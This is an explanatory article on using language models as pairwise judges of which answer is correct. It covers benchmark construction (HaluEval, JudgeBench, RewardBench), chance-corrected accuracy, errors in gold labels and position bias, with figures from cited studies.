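# Language models as judges of which of two answers is correct: order effects, self-preference and what the accuracy figures show

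## What happens when a model is asked which of two answers is correct?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. It can also assess text, including answers that other models wrote, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". In pairwise judging, the model acting as judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or, where the question has a definite answer, the correct one.

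Human raters can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU are cheap, but they only count the words an answer shares with a sample answer, and a false answer can contain nearly all of the sample's words. A language model can respond to meaning, and users can change its criteria by rewriting the instructions. Developers therefore use language models as judges to compare models and to produce preference data for training new ones. How far to trust the results depends on how often the judge picks the right answer and on what else sways it, such as the order of the two answers or which model wrote them.

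### A worked example

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 35,000 examples for testing whether models recognise false statements, includes a question about which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road, in Kentucky, and is also called Midland Trail. The correct answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the wrong one is "U.S. Highway 70". A short passage supplied with the question describes Zilpo Road as a nine-mile byway that starts south of the town of Morehead, and identifies U.S. Highway 60 as both the access road and the historic Midland Trail.

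"U.S. Highway 70" is a hallucinated answer, meaning a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by the given source. It has the same length and wording as the correct answer except for the number, so its form doesn't reveal the error.

The prompt gives the model the role of an "answer judge". It contains the passage, the question, both answers and an instruction to "select the best and correct answer without hallucination and non-factual information". The model must choose one of the two answers, and its verdict is a single sentence. The researchers wrote "The best answer is Answer 1." as an example for it to follow on other questions.

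A program marks a verdict right or wrong by comparing it with the gold label, the dataset's record of which answer is correct. Here the gold label is Answer 1. A gold label can be wrong, and then the program marks the verdict wrong when the judge picks the correct answer.

The highway pair is a mixed pair, meaning that exactly one of its answers is correct. In a same-status pair, both answers are correct or both are wrong, so there is no single correct answer to pick. A judge may not notice this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judged two answers to a problem about a customer who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, but the first answer gave $115 and the second $295. GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly, added them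 up to $295, and declared the second answer correct. When it was given the question without the two answers, it reached $280.

When exactly one answer in each pair is correct, random guessing picks it half the time, so chance accuracy is 50%. A judge that always picks the first answer also scores 50% if the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs. Pairwise accuracy can therefore make a judge seem more capable than it is. If a judge recognises the correct answer in a share *k* of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 80% corresponds to recognising the answer in only 60% of the pairs. This formula is only a rough guide, because real judges do not always either know the answer or guess at random, and persuasive wrong answers can pull their accuracy below 50%.

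### Three ways of asking

A judge can be given the same question in different forms. In single-answer checking, the judge sees one answer and decides whether it is correct. In judging with a reference answer, it also sees a trusted correct answer for comparison.

| Format | What the judge receives | Allowed verdicts | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | The question, "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" | Answer 1 or Answer 2 | Answer 1 |
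| Single-answer checking | The question and "U.S. Highway 70" | Correct or incorrect | Incorrect |
| Judging with a reference answer | The question, "U.S. Highway 70" and the reference "U.S. Highway 60" | Correct or incorrect | Incorrect |

These tasks differ in difficulty. In pairwise judging, the judge only has to rate 60 slightly above 70. In single-answer checking, it has no second answer to compare and must decide whether 70 is wrong. In HaluEval, the judge answers "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer contains false or hallucinated information, while Zheng and colleagues had the judge give a mark from 1 to 10. They noted that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models (10 models give 45 pairs per question, and 100 give 4,950), but that single marks may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

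A judge given a reference answer can check whether a candidate answer matches it instead of working out whether the candidate is correct. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tell their judges not to solve the question again or challenge the reference. An unambiguous paraphrase counts as a match, so "US 60" would pass. References can also be added to pairwise prompts. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 verdicts. The failures fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. This is a large drop, although 20 verdicts is a small sample. The reference was GPT-4's own solution, produced in a separate request, so much of the gain probably came from solving the problem without seeing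 the two candidate answers.

A supporting passage, like the one about Zilpo Road, gives the judge more help than the question alone but less than a reference answer, because the judge still has to find the answer in the passage. In 2023, giving ChatGPT relevant Wikipedia passages raised its accuracy at checking single answers to HaluEval questions from 62.6% to 76.8%. Readers therefore need to know what material a judge was given to interpret its score.

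### Testing a judge and ranking with a judge

A verdict can be used to test the judge or to rank the models that wrote the answers. Suppose that Model X answered "U.S. Highway 60", Model Y answered "U.S. Highway 70", and the judge picked the first. A researcher who is testing the judge compares the verdict with the gold label and, if the two match, gives the judge a point toward its accuracy figure. A researcher who is ranking the models counts the verdict as a win for Model X, and may have no gold label to check it against.

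*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs of answers to knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, with one objectively correct answer in each pair. Arena-Hard ranks models by having GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). The resulting scores do not measure GPT-4's own accuracy.

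The difference matters because a test of correctness needs mixed pairs, while a ranking uses whatever answers the models write. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had judges compare answers from 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and almost 60% of the comparisons were same-status pairs. If Models X and Y both answer "U.S. Highway 60" and Y adds a sentence about the Midland Trail, the judge still has to pick a winner on some basis other than correctness. Accuracy on mixed pairs doesn't directly measure how judges decide such cases.

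### How a program reads the verdict

The most common method is to have the judge write out its verdict. Zheng and colleagues prompt the judge to write a short comparison of the two answers, followed by a letter in double square brackets, which a program can find and count. Some prompts, such as Arena-Hard's, also have the judge write its own answer to the question before it analyses the two candidates.

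Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, quote Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current Anthropic model, judging two answers to a question. A user had asked an AI assistant how far the assistant was from Paris. Answer A explained that an artificial intelligence has no physical location, while Answer B expressed uncertainty about the distance. Claude wrote that A corrected the question's false premise and that B wrongly implied a location, and it ended with the letter A. The researchers had also inserted a claim that 90% of people preferred B. Claude mentioned the claim but disregarded it because it was not a measure of accuracy.

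Other prompts ask for the verdict alone. The simplest judge in *JudgeBench* names its preferred answer without an explanation, and the prompt from Remeli and Hardt ends with the question "1 or 2?". A model that gives only a verdict may still have reasoned first, since many current models work through a hidden draft before they answer. Evaluators can often limit that draft, but with some models they cannot switch it off.

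A typed decision model takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The option with the highest probability is the verdict. For the highway pair, such a model might return 0.97 for Answer 1 and 0.03 for Answer 2 (invented figures). A result of 0.55 against 0.45 would give the same verdict with much less confidence. Most of these models are ordinary language models that developers have retrained. Perplexity Decider, for example, is the open model Qwen3.8-27B with a component that outputs probabilities in place of text.

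Li and colleagues reproduce a complete exchange with TypeSafe's typed decision model, JEV. The request contained a ledger entry for the delivery of 11 crates, the claim that 11 crates had arrived, and three options: supported, contradicted and unknown. JEV returned a probability of 1 for "supported" and 0 for the other two. The researchers also had ordinary language models state probabilities, but these models write the numbers as part of their text, and the numbers may not match how often the models are right.

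Typed decision models appeal mainly because they are cheaper and faster. Lukassen and colleagues found that a typical text-writing judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much per verdict and took six times as long, mostly because it had to write an explanation. Typed decision models give no reasons that a person could check. Reward models, which developers use to train other models, score each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one.

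Prompts also differ on whether they allow ties. The 2023 prompt from Zheng and colleagues did, whereas the two 2026 studies of typed decision models force a choice between A and B. The HaluEval prompt also forces a choice, but permits a random pick when the two answers are the same. Two judges choosing at random agree half the time when there are two possible verdicts and a third of the time when there are three. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 66% of votes with ties included and on 85% with ties left out. Even when the prompt forces a choice, a text-writing judge may refuse and a typed decision model may return exactly 50/50. Lukassen and colleagues leave such cases out of their figures, while Li and colleagues count invalid replies as errors.

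### How the practice spread

Several groups were already using language models as judges in early 2023, but Zheng and colleagues published the first systematic study of the method that June. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. For MT-Bench, 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another (81%). The researchers concluded that a strong model could stand in for human raters at far lower cost.

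The raters, however, were voting on which answer they preferred. The judge's instructions covered helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, and the researchers acknowledged that their measure combined such qualities. A judge can agree closely with people who like a well-written wrong answer and still be poor at checking facts. The paper also named three biases that later work has studied at length. Judges favoured answers in a certain position, favoured longer answers, and seemed to favour their own, though the data were too limited to settle the last point.

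The method still spread quickly. *FairJudge* (2026) lists models that researchers trained or adapted for judging, beginning in 2023 with JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, which scores answers against written criteria. Arena-Hard followed in 2024 as an automatic substitute for Chatbot Arena's human votes, and in October of that year *JudgeBench* tested the judges themselves. TypeSafe introduced JEV in September 2026. By early October, Lukassen and colleagues could choose from eight typed decision models on a single online service.

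## Where do the test pairs come from, and how well do current models score on them?

Each mixed pair contains a right answer and a believable wrong one. Many existing question sets include right answers, but believable wrong ones are harder to get. Some test builders have a model invent them, some write them by hand, and some collect the mistakes models make when asked for the correct answer.

The source of the test pairs affects what a score means. If the wrong answers tend to be longer than the right ones, or come from a different writer, a judge can pick the right answer without using any knowledge of the subject.

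### Invented wrong answers: HaluEval and TruthfulQA

The question-answering part of HaluEval, the source of the highway example, starts from existing questions that come with a supporting passage and a correct answer. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, then picked the more convincing one, in order to keep only wrong answers that are hard to detect. The "answer judge" prompt comes from this filtering step, in which ChatGPT read the pair of highways as a worked example and then chose between two answers that were both supposed to be false.

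The gold label for these pairs only records where each answer came from, so the dataset's own answer counts as correct and ChatGPT's counts as hallucinated. Nobody checked the pairs one by one, though human annotators did label a separate part of HaluEval, which contains ChatGPT's replies to ordinary user requests.

A judge could do well on HaluEval pairs just by recognising ChatGPT's style, because ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers but not the right ones. ChatGPT often wrote a sentence where the dataset has only a name or a date, so preferring the shorter answer would also help. The filtering step may also have kept some answers that are labelled wrong but are actually correct. ChatGPT chose the most convincing candidates, and an invented answer that happens to be true, or that rewords the correct one, is very convincing.

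TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to a person who eats watermelon seeds. People wrote both the true and the false answers. The original multiple-choice version gave a model one true answer and several false ones. In January 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that using a few simple rules about the options picks out the true answer about 80% of the time, even with the question hidden. One weakness was that several false options often repeated the same misconception in different words, which made the true answer the odd one out.

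A two-option version of TruthfulQA, released the same month in response, pairs the best true answer with the best false one. Having only two options removes the odd-one-out shortcut. Models scored about the same on the old and new versions, so they had probably not been using the shortcut much. The change matters more for future models, which might learn to use it. The questions have also been online since 2021, so many models may have been trained on them, and the new version does not fix that.

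### Real mistakes: JudgeBench

JudgeBench pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, answered questions from existing tests several times each, and an automatic check compared its answers with the known solution or, for programming questions, ran the code. The questions that got both right and wrong answers yielded 350 pairs. A second set of 270 pairs uses answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

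The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge can't use authorship to tell which is correct. Length doesn't help either. Li and colleagues found that the longer answer was the correct one in 49.7% of the pairs whose answers differ noticeably in length. The test includes only questions that GPT-4o got wrong at least once, which makes it especially hard for judges at GPT-4o's level.

The gold label depends on the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. One question asks how far a parachutist falls before reaching 95% of terminal speed. The first answer reaches the correct option, 345 metres, through a faulty derivation, and the second ends at 270 metres. GPT-6 picked the first with a stated probability of 0.94, while JEV gave 0.91 to the second. A judge that also weighs the reasoning could reasonably be unsure which to pick. Li and colleagues tested whether such cases explain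 JEV's errors by telling it to put the correctness of the final answer first and rerunning all 350 pairs. Its accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 79.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Preferred and rejected answers: RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench contains almost 3,000 pairs from four areas: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each pair has a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, but the reason for the choice varies. In the programming pairs, the rejected answer contains a bug. In some of the safety pairs, the chosen answer refuses a harmful request. In one of the chat pairs, the user asks for one more line of a poem, and the rejected answer supplies six. A RewardBench score therefore only partly measures correctness.

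The test's layout can also distort a judge's score. The test was designed for reward models, which score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter. The data list the chosen answer first and the rejected answer second. If a program copies them into a pairwise prompt in that order, answer A is always correct, and a judge that always writes "A" scores 100%.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that the standard way of loading RewardBench for text-writing judges puts the correct answer in the same position in every pair. They expected this to make the results meaningless, because a label that never changes cannot show whether a judge tells good answers from bad ones. They therefore shuffled the order separately for each pair, using a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce it. Their judges then scored between 82.9% and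 95.6%. RewardBench's official script for text-writing judges shuffles the answers too. Readers of RewardBench scores from other sources need to know whether the evaluators also shuffled the answers.

RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, gives each prompt one preferred answer and three rejected ones, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. The prompts cover factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following and safety. A further category contains prompts with several equally good answers, and evaluators leave it out when the judge must name a single winner. On a sample of 100 prompts, Li and colleagues measured accuracies of 75% for GPT-6, 73% for JEV and 79% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model. With so few prompts, the differences could easily be due to chance.

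### What current judges score

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, testing 21 judges from nine providers on JudgeBench, RewardBench and MT-Bench in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. For the accuracy figures, each judge gave one verdict per pair. Other runs repeated prompts or swapped the answers to measure consistency and position bias. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning where they could and limited it elsewhere, partly so that long reasoning would not cut off the verdict.

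JudgeBench separated the judges far more than the other two tests did. Scores ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, to 96.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, which by the rough formula for guessing corresponds to recognising the correct answer in a third of the pairs. On MT-Bench, where the labels record what people preferred, GPT-4o scored 83.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%, so the two judges would look almost equally good on that test alone.

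Two later studies cover newer models. Li and colleagues tested 17 judges in September 2026, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 typed decision models and four text-writing models that November.

| Judge | JudgeBench (%) | RewardBench (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5 | 82.9 | Norman and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 88.3 | Norman and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4, no hidden reasoning | 81.2 | 94.0 | Norman and colleagues |
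| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6 | 94.3 | Norman and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, limited reasoning | 96.4 | 95.6 | Norman and colleagues |
| JEV 1.13 | 78.6 | 92.5 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 87.4 | 94.3 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 90.9 | 92.5 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 93.1 | 92.9 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 93.1 | 92.5 | Li and colleagues |
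| JEV 1.14 | 82.3 | not tested | Subramanian |
| GPT-5.6, no hidden reasoning | 84.4 | not tested | Subramanian |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1 | not tested | Subramanian |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | not tested | Subramanian |

The strongest judges now score about 93% to 96% on JudgeBench. On RewardBench 2, Subramanian measured 88.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 87.8% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, using 300 prompts.

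The same model can get quite different scores in different studies. GPT-5.4 scored almost ten points higher with Li and colleagues than with Norman and colleagues, probably because it could reason before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nine points lower with Li and colleagues. Their judges returned only a verdict and probabilities, whereas Norman and colleagues also recorded written reasoning, so Gemini may have been less able to work through the problem in writing. The studies also used different prompts, and neither tested these explanations directly.

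Gemini's 96.4% may also be slightly too high, because Norman and colleagues left ties out of their percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher than Gemini on their other measure, which corrects for chance agreement, and Gemini's two figures are consistent only if some of its verdicts were excluded from the percentage. If those verdicts were ties, the figures imply that Gemini called about 5% of the pairs a tie. Counting these as errors would lower its accuracy to roughly 92%, against about 94% for Opus.

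Published scores on HaluEval mostly come from checking single answers. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 was only moderately better than guessing at this task. A year later, Li and colleagues tested 15 language models and typed decision models on 3,000 answers, with the supporting passage in the prompt, and the models gave the right verdict on 84% to 90% of them. The labels are a large part of the reason this range is so narrow.

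### Where judges fail

An overall score doesn't show which pairs a judge gets wrong. Li and colleagues took items from RewardBench, JudgeBench, HaluEval and RM-Bench, sorted them by the skill each one tests, and compared JEV with GPT-6 on them. RM-Bench is a set of pairs in which the same answers appear in plainer and more elaborate styles.

| What the item tests | Items | JEV (%) | GPT-6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
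| Chat quality | 1,272 | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 1,209 | 96.5 | 94.5 |
| Facts, with evidence supplied | 3,000 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Expert knowledge | 143 | 83.9 | 90.9 |
| Code | 1,302 | 78.8 | 91.7 |
| Mathematics | 1,179 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 98 | 68.4 | 95.9 |

In the first three rows, JEV is within about two points of GPT-6. In the other four, it trails by 7 to 28 points. The researchers explain the pattern by whether a judge can find the correct answer in the text or has to work it out. If a passage names U.S. Highway 60, the judge only has to compare the passage with the two answers. With a logic puzzle, it has to solve the puzzle or at least check each step, and JEV returns its probabilities without first writing out any steps.

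The programming pairs include both kinds of task, and the scores on them support this explanation. On RewardBench's pairs, where the bug is visible in the code, both judges scored at least 99%. On JudgeBench's pairs, where a judge has to trace what the code would do, JEV scored 21 points lower than the other judge. That figure comes from only 42 pairs, but JEV was also 17 points behind on the 963 code comparisons from RM-Bench.

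JEV tends to make errors on items that other language-model judges also get wrong. The researchers measured the difficulty of each item by how many of 13 other judges got it wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 99.7%. On items of medium difficulty, which three to five of the other judges got wrong, JEV scored 72% and GPT-6 85%. A test with mostly easy pairs would therefore show almost no difference between them, which is roughly what happens on RewardBench, where both score 92.5%. Skywork shows an even sharper contrast, scoring 94.0% on RewardBench and 71.1% on JudgeBench.

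Li and colleagues found a similar result when they fixed their procedure in advance and ran JEV and GPT-6 on two sets of pairs that neither had judged earlier in the study. On 400 pairs from PPE, a collection in which an automatic check has marked each answer right or wrong, JEV scored 78.2% and GPT-6 88.2%. On 170 pairs from JudgeBench's Claude set, they scored 70.9% and 94.7%. JEV matched GPT-6 on one part of PPE, the general knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, with 90.0% against 88.8%. So a judge that cannot reason at length can sometimes handle questions that require knowledge.

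Results are similar outside pairwise judging. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 25 model configurations on about 11,000 questions with fixed options, typically five. Typed decision models did best when the input contained the evidence, but fell behind text-writing models in medicine, finance and law, where the model has to supply specialist knowledge itself.

Typed decision models' deficit on JudgeBench comes mostly from their lack of reasoning rather than their small size. Subramanian compared Kev-4B, a typed decision model, with Qwen3.5-4B, a text-writing model of the same size. Qwen scored 65.6% with its reasoning switched off, about the same as Kev's 66.6%, and 84.0% with reasoning on. With reasoning on, Qwen took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, against 0.7 seconds for Kev.

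A judge that is given a reference answer can also skip this reasoning. When GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each JudgeBench question, JEV 1.14's score rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, and 11 of the 14 typed decision models reached at least 90%. These scores depend on GPT-5.6 having solved the problem, so they are weak evidence of whether JEV could have found the mistake without help.

### How often are the gold labels wrong?

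All of these figures measure agreement with the gold labels, and Li and colleagues checked how often those labels were wrong. They took 990 items: 400 RewardBench pairs, all 350 JudgeBench pairs and 240 HaluEval answers. JEV or GPT-6 had given a verdict that differed from the label on 163 of them. The researchers added 20 items on which both judges had matched the label.

A member of the research team then judged all 183 items without seeing the labels or the verdicts. The plan had called for a second person, but a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, took that role. The two disagreed on 39 items, and one of the paper's authors made the final decision on those. An audit by outsiders would have been more convincing, though the blinding makes it hard to see how the team could have favoured either judge.

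The audit confirmed that GPT-6 is a better judge than JEV on JudgeBench. The two models gave different verdicts on 69 pairs. The human verdict matched GPT-6's on 57 of these and JEV's on one, and was undecided on the other 11. On the reasoning pairs alone, it matched GPT-6's on 27 and JEV's on none. Incorrect labels therefore cannot explain JEV's low score.

HaluEval did much worse in the audit. JEV and GPT-6 both contradicted the label on 26 of the 240 answers, and the audit found that the judges were right on 24 of them. In 23 of those, the answer was labelled hallucinated although the supplied passage supported it. The filtering step would be expected to produce such errors, because ChatGPT was supposed to write false answers but sometimes wrote true ones, and nobody checked them.

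In one pair, the correct answer is "1930s" and the supposedly hallucinated one is "the period of Great Depression". JEV accepted the second answer as equivalent, and the program marked it wrong. Whether the two match depends on how exact an answer the question needs, but few people would call the second one made up.

In other cases, it is unclear whether the label is wrong. HaluEval labels the answer "President López" as hallucinated, for example. The question is about who restored something, and the passage mentions Antonio López de Santa Anna but does not state who did it, so careful readers can disagree about whether the answer follows from the passage. GPT-6 called the answer supported, with a probability of 0.95, while JEV, Claude Fable 5.1 and the human annotator agreed with the label.

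### Two meanings of "hallucinated"

Some label errors arise because the labels follow a different definition of hallucination from the one the test uses. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied this with 900 answers that three small open models gave to 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. These question sets supply only short reference answers, and many researchers have a program or a language model compare each new answer with the reference and label it correct or hallucinated.

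Suppose the reference is "U.S. Highway 60" and a model answers "U.S. Highway 60, which runs through Morehead". The added detail is true but does not appear in the reference, so it counts as a hallucination if the term means anything the reference does not support, but not if it means a false statement. Both definitions cover answers that contradict the reference or add something false, so they differ only when an answer adds something true.

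A human annotator, who could consult outside sources, labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second annotator labelled 300 of them and mostly agreed. Seven language models then labelled the same answers under different instructions. When told to flag answers that the reference didn't support, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers from the Mistral model as hallucinated. When told to flag false statements instead, it flagged 40 of them, but it also missed 17 answers that the annotator had found false. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms fell only from 28 to 24, apparently because it had interpreted the first instructions more loosely.

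The researchers also cut the extra details from answers and had the answers labelled again under the stricter instruction. The share of correct answers labelled as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the extra details had caused many of the false alarms.

The study looked at single answers, but its findings matter for anyone who builds pairs from automatic labels. Such a pair could contain two correct answers, with the longer one labelled as hallucinated. A judge that preferred short answers would then score well, while one that checked the facts would have to guess because both answers are correct. HaluEval's question-answering part differs because it supplies a passage and tests whether the answer follows from it. Valjakka and colleagues point out that support from the source is often the right standard when a task supplies evidence.

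### Why label errors limit the scores

If some labels are wrong, a judge that is always right cannot score 100%. Let *e* be the share of wrong labels and *a* the judge's true accuracy, and assume that the judge is equally accurate on items with right and wrong labels. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90% and a judge with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%. The wrong labels shrink the gap between the two judges from five points to four.

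The audit changed 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels, or about 12%, so a perfect judge would have matched the original labels on only 212 answers, a score of 88.3%. A judge can score higher only by making some of the same mistakes as the dataset. GPT-5.2 matched 215 labels, so if the audit is right, it agreed with at least three wrong ones, which raised its score.

Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking, because they don't affect all judges equally. With the original labels, JEV scored 87.5% on these answers and GPT-6 scored 86.7%. With the corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%. JEV then had ten errors and GPT-6 had four, which is too few to measure the gap precisely. The limit of 88.3% may also be too high, because the audit examined only six of the HaluEval answers on which both judges had matched the label. It could have missed answers where the label and both judges were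 wrong.

On JudgeBench, the problem is more often a pair without a clear winner than a wrong label. GPT-6 missed 24 of the 350 pairs according to the gold labels. The human verdict matched the label on only five of those, matched GPT-6's choice on two, and was undecided on the other 17, in several cases because both answers seemed acceptable. GPT-6 scored 93.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7%. That difference is about six pairs, so it could come entirely from pairs that a careful person could not decide.

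## Why does the order of the two answers change the verdict?

A judge comparing two answers can favor one because of its place in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. Suppose a judge picks "U.S. Highway 60" when that answer comes first, but "U.S. Highway 70" when the two are swapped. It has picked the first answer both times, so its verdict depends on the order of the answers rather than on which one is correct.

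### How to measure it

Evaluators usually send each pair of answers to the judge twice, once in each order. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different answer the second time. Measuring it requires no gold labels, because the order doesn't affect which answer is better. But a low flip rate doesn't show that a judge is right, because a judge that picks the wrong answer in both orders never flips. The flip rate also includes verdicts that would have changed if the evaluator had simply resent the same prompt.

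Both-order accuracy is the share of mixed pairs on which the judge picks the correct answer in both orders. It can be low because the judge can't tell which answer is correct or because position bias changes its verdict, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

Another measure is |P(first wins) − 0.5|, where P(first wins) is the share of verdicts, across both orders, that went to the answer shown first. Each answer is shown first once, so a judge that must choose and has no position bias picks the first answer in half of its verdicts. The measure runs from 0 to 0.5. It misses preferences that cancel out, so a judge that favours the first answer on mathematics questions and the second on history questions can score 0.

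A judge might pick the correct answer in either order on 80% of the pairs and always pick the first answer on the rest. In random order, the correct answer comes first in half of the remaining 20%, so the judge scores 90%. Its both-order accuracy is 80%, because it gets each of those remaining pairs right in only one order. If the dataset always lists the correct answer first, the same judge scores 100%.

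The table compares this judge with four other imaginary ones. The last always picks the longer answer, on pairs where length is unrelated to correctness.

| Judge | Accuracy, random order (%) | Accuracy, correct answer always first (%) | Both-order accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) | Distance of first-place share from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 80%, picks the first answer on the rest | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.10 |
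| Knows 80%, flips a coin on the rest | 90 | 90 | 85 | 10 | 0 |
| Flips a coin on every pair | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Always picks the first answer | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The coin-flipping judge has a both-order accuracy of 25%, because it must pick the correct answer in both orders. Chance level on most other accuracy measures is 50%, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. The judge that prefers longer answers gets a perfect score on the last two measures, although it does not assess correctness.

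When the judge must choose one of the two answers, a flipped pair always contains one correct and one incorrect verdict, so both-order accuracy equals the average accuracy over the two orders minus half the flip rate. The share of verdicts for the answer shown first can differ from 0.5 by at most half the flip rate, and it differs by that much only when all flips favour the same position.

The first relation gives a rough estimate of how often a judge is correct in both orders, which single-order scores don't show. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 64.5% and a flip rate of 36.7% for Qwen 3 8B, which implies a both-order accuracy of about 46%. For Claude Opus 4.6, an accuracy of 95.6% and a flip rate of 2.2% imply about 94.5%. Both estimates are approximate because the accuracy figures come from separate runs and leave out ties.

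### Early findings

In 2023, the order of the answers could decide which model won a comparison. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, with a prompt that told them not to let the order affect their judgment. One comparison was between ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open model. ChatGPT, as the judge, favored the second answer, so Vicuna won on 2 questions when its answers came first and on 66 when they came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer, and Vicuna's wins fell from 41 to 19 when its answers were moved to second place.

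Against a weaker opponent, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna won 92.5% of the time whether its answer came first or second when GPT-4 was the judge, and swapping the order changed only 4 of the 80 verdicts. The researchers then grouped the pairs by score difference and found that GPT-4 often changed its verdict when the scores were at most one point apart, but seldom when they were three or more apart. Both judges are long obsolete, but later studies have also found that verdicts change more often when the pairs are close.

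### Close pairs flip most

In *Judging the Judges*, a study of position bias, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges. Each pair consisted of a model's answer and a fixed opponent's answer. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same answer in both orders 82% of the time, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro did so 57% of the time. The length of the answers made little difference, but the gap in quality between them mattered much more. Judges were most consistent when one answer was clearly better and least consistent when the two were evenly matched.

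Part of this result follows from the way Shi and colleagues calculated the gap. They had no outside measure of quality, so they used the judges' verdicts and counted every flip as half a win for each side. A large gap was therefore possible only where flips were rare. If a judge flipped on every pair, both sides would have a win rate of 50% and the gap would be zero, however much the answers differed in quality.

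In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled the gap in quality between answers by choosing which models wrote them. For easy pairs, they took answers from six models of very different ability. For hard pairs, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all six answers. Inconsistent verdicts rose by about 200% on the hard pairs, and even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of them. These figures reflect chance as well as position bias, and they include cases where the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Among human raters, inconsistency measured the same way reached 33% on complex tasks.

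The clearest evidence comes from *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), because people had already rated the texts it used. One collection had 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other had 200 student essays with human marks. Six small or mid-sized models judged pairs of these texts in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders 66% of the time on the quarter of passage pairs that the teachers' ratings put closest together, and 96% of the time on the quarter furthest apart. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 57% and 96%.

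One explanation that fits these results is that layout has a small influence on the judge, which changes the verdict only when the content gives nearly equal reasons to choose either answer. The probabilities from typed decision models are consistent with this. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers, or adding one of several other irrelevant cues, reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

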